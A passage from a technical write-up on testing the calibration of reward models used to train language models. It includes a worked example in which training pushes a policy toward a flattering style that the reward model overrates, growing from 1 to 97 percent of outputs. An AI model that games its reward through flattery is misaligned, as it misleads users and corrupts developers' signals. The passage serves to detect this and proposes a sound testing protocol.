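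A single accuracy figure would also average out differences when it covers labels collected under different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on helpfulness labels, harmlessness labels and a mixture of the two, and tested how often each picked the more helpful response. The model trained on helpfulness was right 72.6 percent of the time, the one trained on the mixture 68.2 percent, and the one trained on harmlessness 49.5 percent, no better than guessing.

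When nobody recorded the instructions, the r² from distributional preference learning (the share of variation in utility explained) can serve as a warning sign. It was lower for the combined labels in both the mean-and-variance version and the version with a fixed list of utilities.

| Training labels | r², mean-and-variance version | r², version with a fixed list of utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
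| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

An r² value means little by itself, since the values from the two versions differ by 0.26 on the same helpfulness labels. It also doesn't measure calibration. Both parts of the ratio come from the model's own output, so a model can have a high r² and still predict the wrong win rates.

A set of reward functions is pairwise calibrated if its weighted votes match the split in people's preferences on every pair. Testing this requires several labels per pair and an allowance for noise in them. If opinion on a pair is evenly divided and five people label it, the recorded share has a variance of 0.05 around the true share, so a perfect set would appear to have a squared error of 0.05. That would hide the difference between a perfect set and one with a true error of 0.01. Multiplying the errors from two separate votes removes this bias.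 Halpern and colleagues also ask whether a set that fits a finite dataset generalises to an unseen population, which a developer can check by keeping some annotators out of training entirely.

### Testing after the policy changes

Training a language model against a reward model changes which responses the reward model scores. Suppose we compare a language model's outputs with a reference response that scores 0. At first, 99 percent of the outputs also score 0 and win half their comparisons, as predicted. The other 1 percent use a flattering style that scores 4. The reward model predicts that these outputs will win 98 percent of their comparisons, but they win only 50 percent. Because they are rare, the ECE is 0.005.

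Now the developer trains the language model on these scores with a KL penalty. The table uses the exact solution, which multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(score/λ).

| | Share of flattering outputs | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.005 |
| After training, λ = 1 | 36% | 0.17 |
| After training, λ = 0.5 | 97% | 0.47 |

The reward model is the same throughout. The first test was accurate for the outputs it covered, but it gave almost no weight to the error that training would exploit.

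Studies that measure the trained policy's performance give only indirect evidence about this problem. Zhou and Biyik found that reward models that fit preferences noticeably better did not lead to better robot controllers. However, the controllers learned from a fixed set of recorded movements, which limits how much a policy can exploit errors in the reward model.

Peng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with WildReward. The Llama model's average score on six benchmarks rose only from 58.1 to 58.6 when WildReward scored responses collected before training. It rose to 62.6 when WildReward scored new responses the model wrote during training, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM scored them. They suggest that the old responses no longer resembled what the model was writing. WildReward was both better calibrated and more accurate than ArmoRM on RM-Bench, so the result doesn't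 show how much calibration contributed. Benchmark scores also don't measure whether the reward model's predicted win rates still match people's choices on the new responses.

### A testing protocol

A developer should first write down what the probabilities are supposed to predict. "The share of adult users in Britain who would choose this answer over that one" and "the chance that this answer is factually correct" are both testable targets, but they need different labels. If the target is average utility, ordinary comparisons can't show whether the scores are right, even if the probabilities match the observed choice rates exactly.

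When the target is a population, at least two people drawn at random from it should label each test pair, without seeing each other's answers. The test should include both people and prompts that were not used in training, and the responses should appear in random order. If the same people judge some pairs again later, the developer can estimate how much of the disagreement comes from individuals answering inconsistently.

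The report should give the Brier score or log loss beside the ECE, and state the number and type of bins and the count in each. It should give these figures before and after any rescaling, and for a model that always predicts 50 percent. With two votes per pair, it can also give the squared error of the predictions from the split. Votes from the same person are related, so a developer who estimates uncertainty by resampling should resample people instead of single votes.

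The developer should then repeat the calculation for each group of people and each kind of prompt. Measuring a win rate near 73 percent with a standard error of 2.5 points takes about 315 independent votes from a group in that bin alone. For small groups, a few wide bins and a proper score will be more reliable than a detailed diagram.

After training the language model, the developer should sample new responses from it and have people compare them with each other and with old ones. The developer should collect extra labels for the highest-scoring responses, because further training will make them more common. If the reward model is overconfident on those responses but still ranks them correctly, rescaling may be enough. If people prefer the lower-scoring responses, no positive rescaling can help, and the developer needs to retrain the reward model on the new comparisons before using it again.
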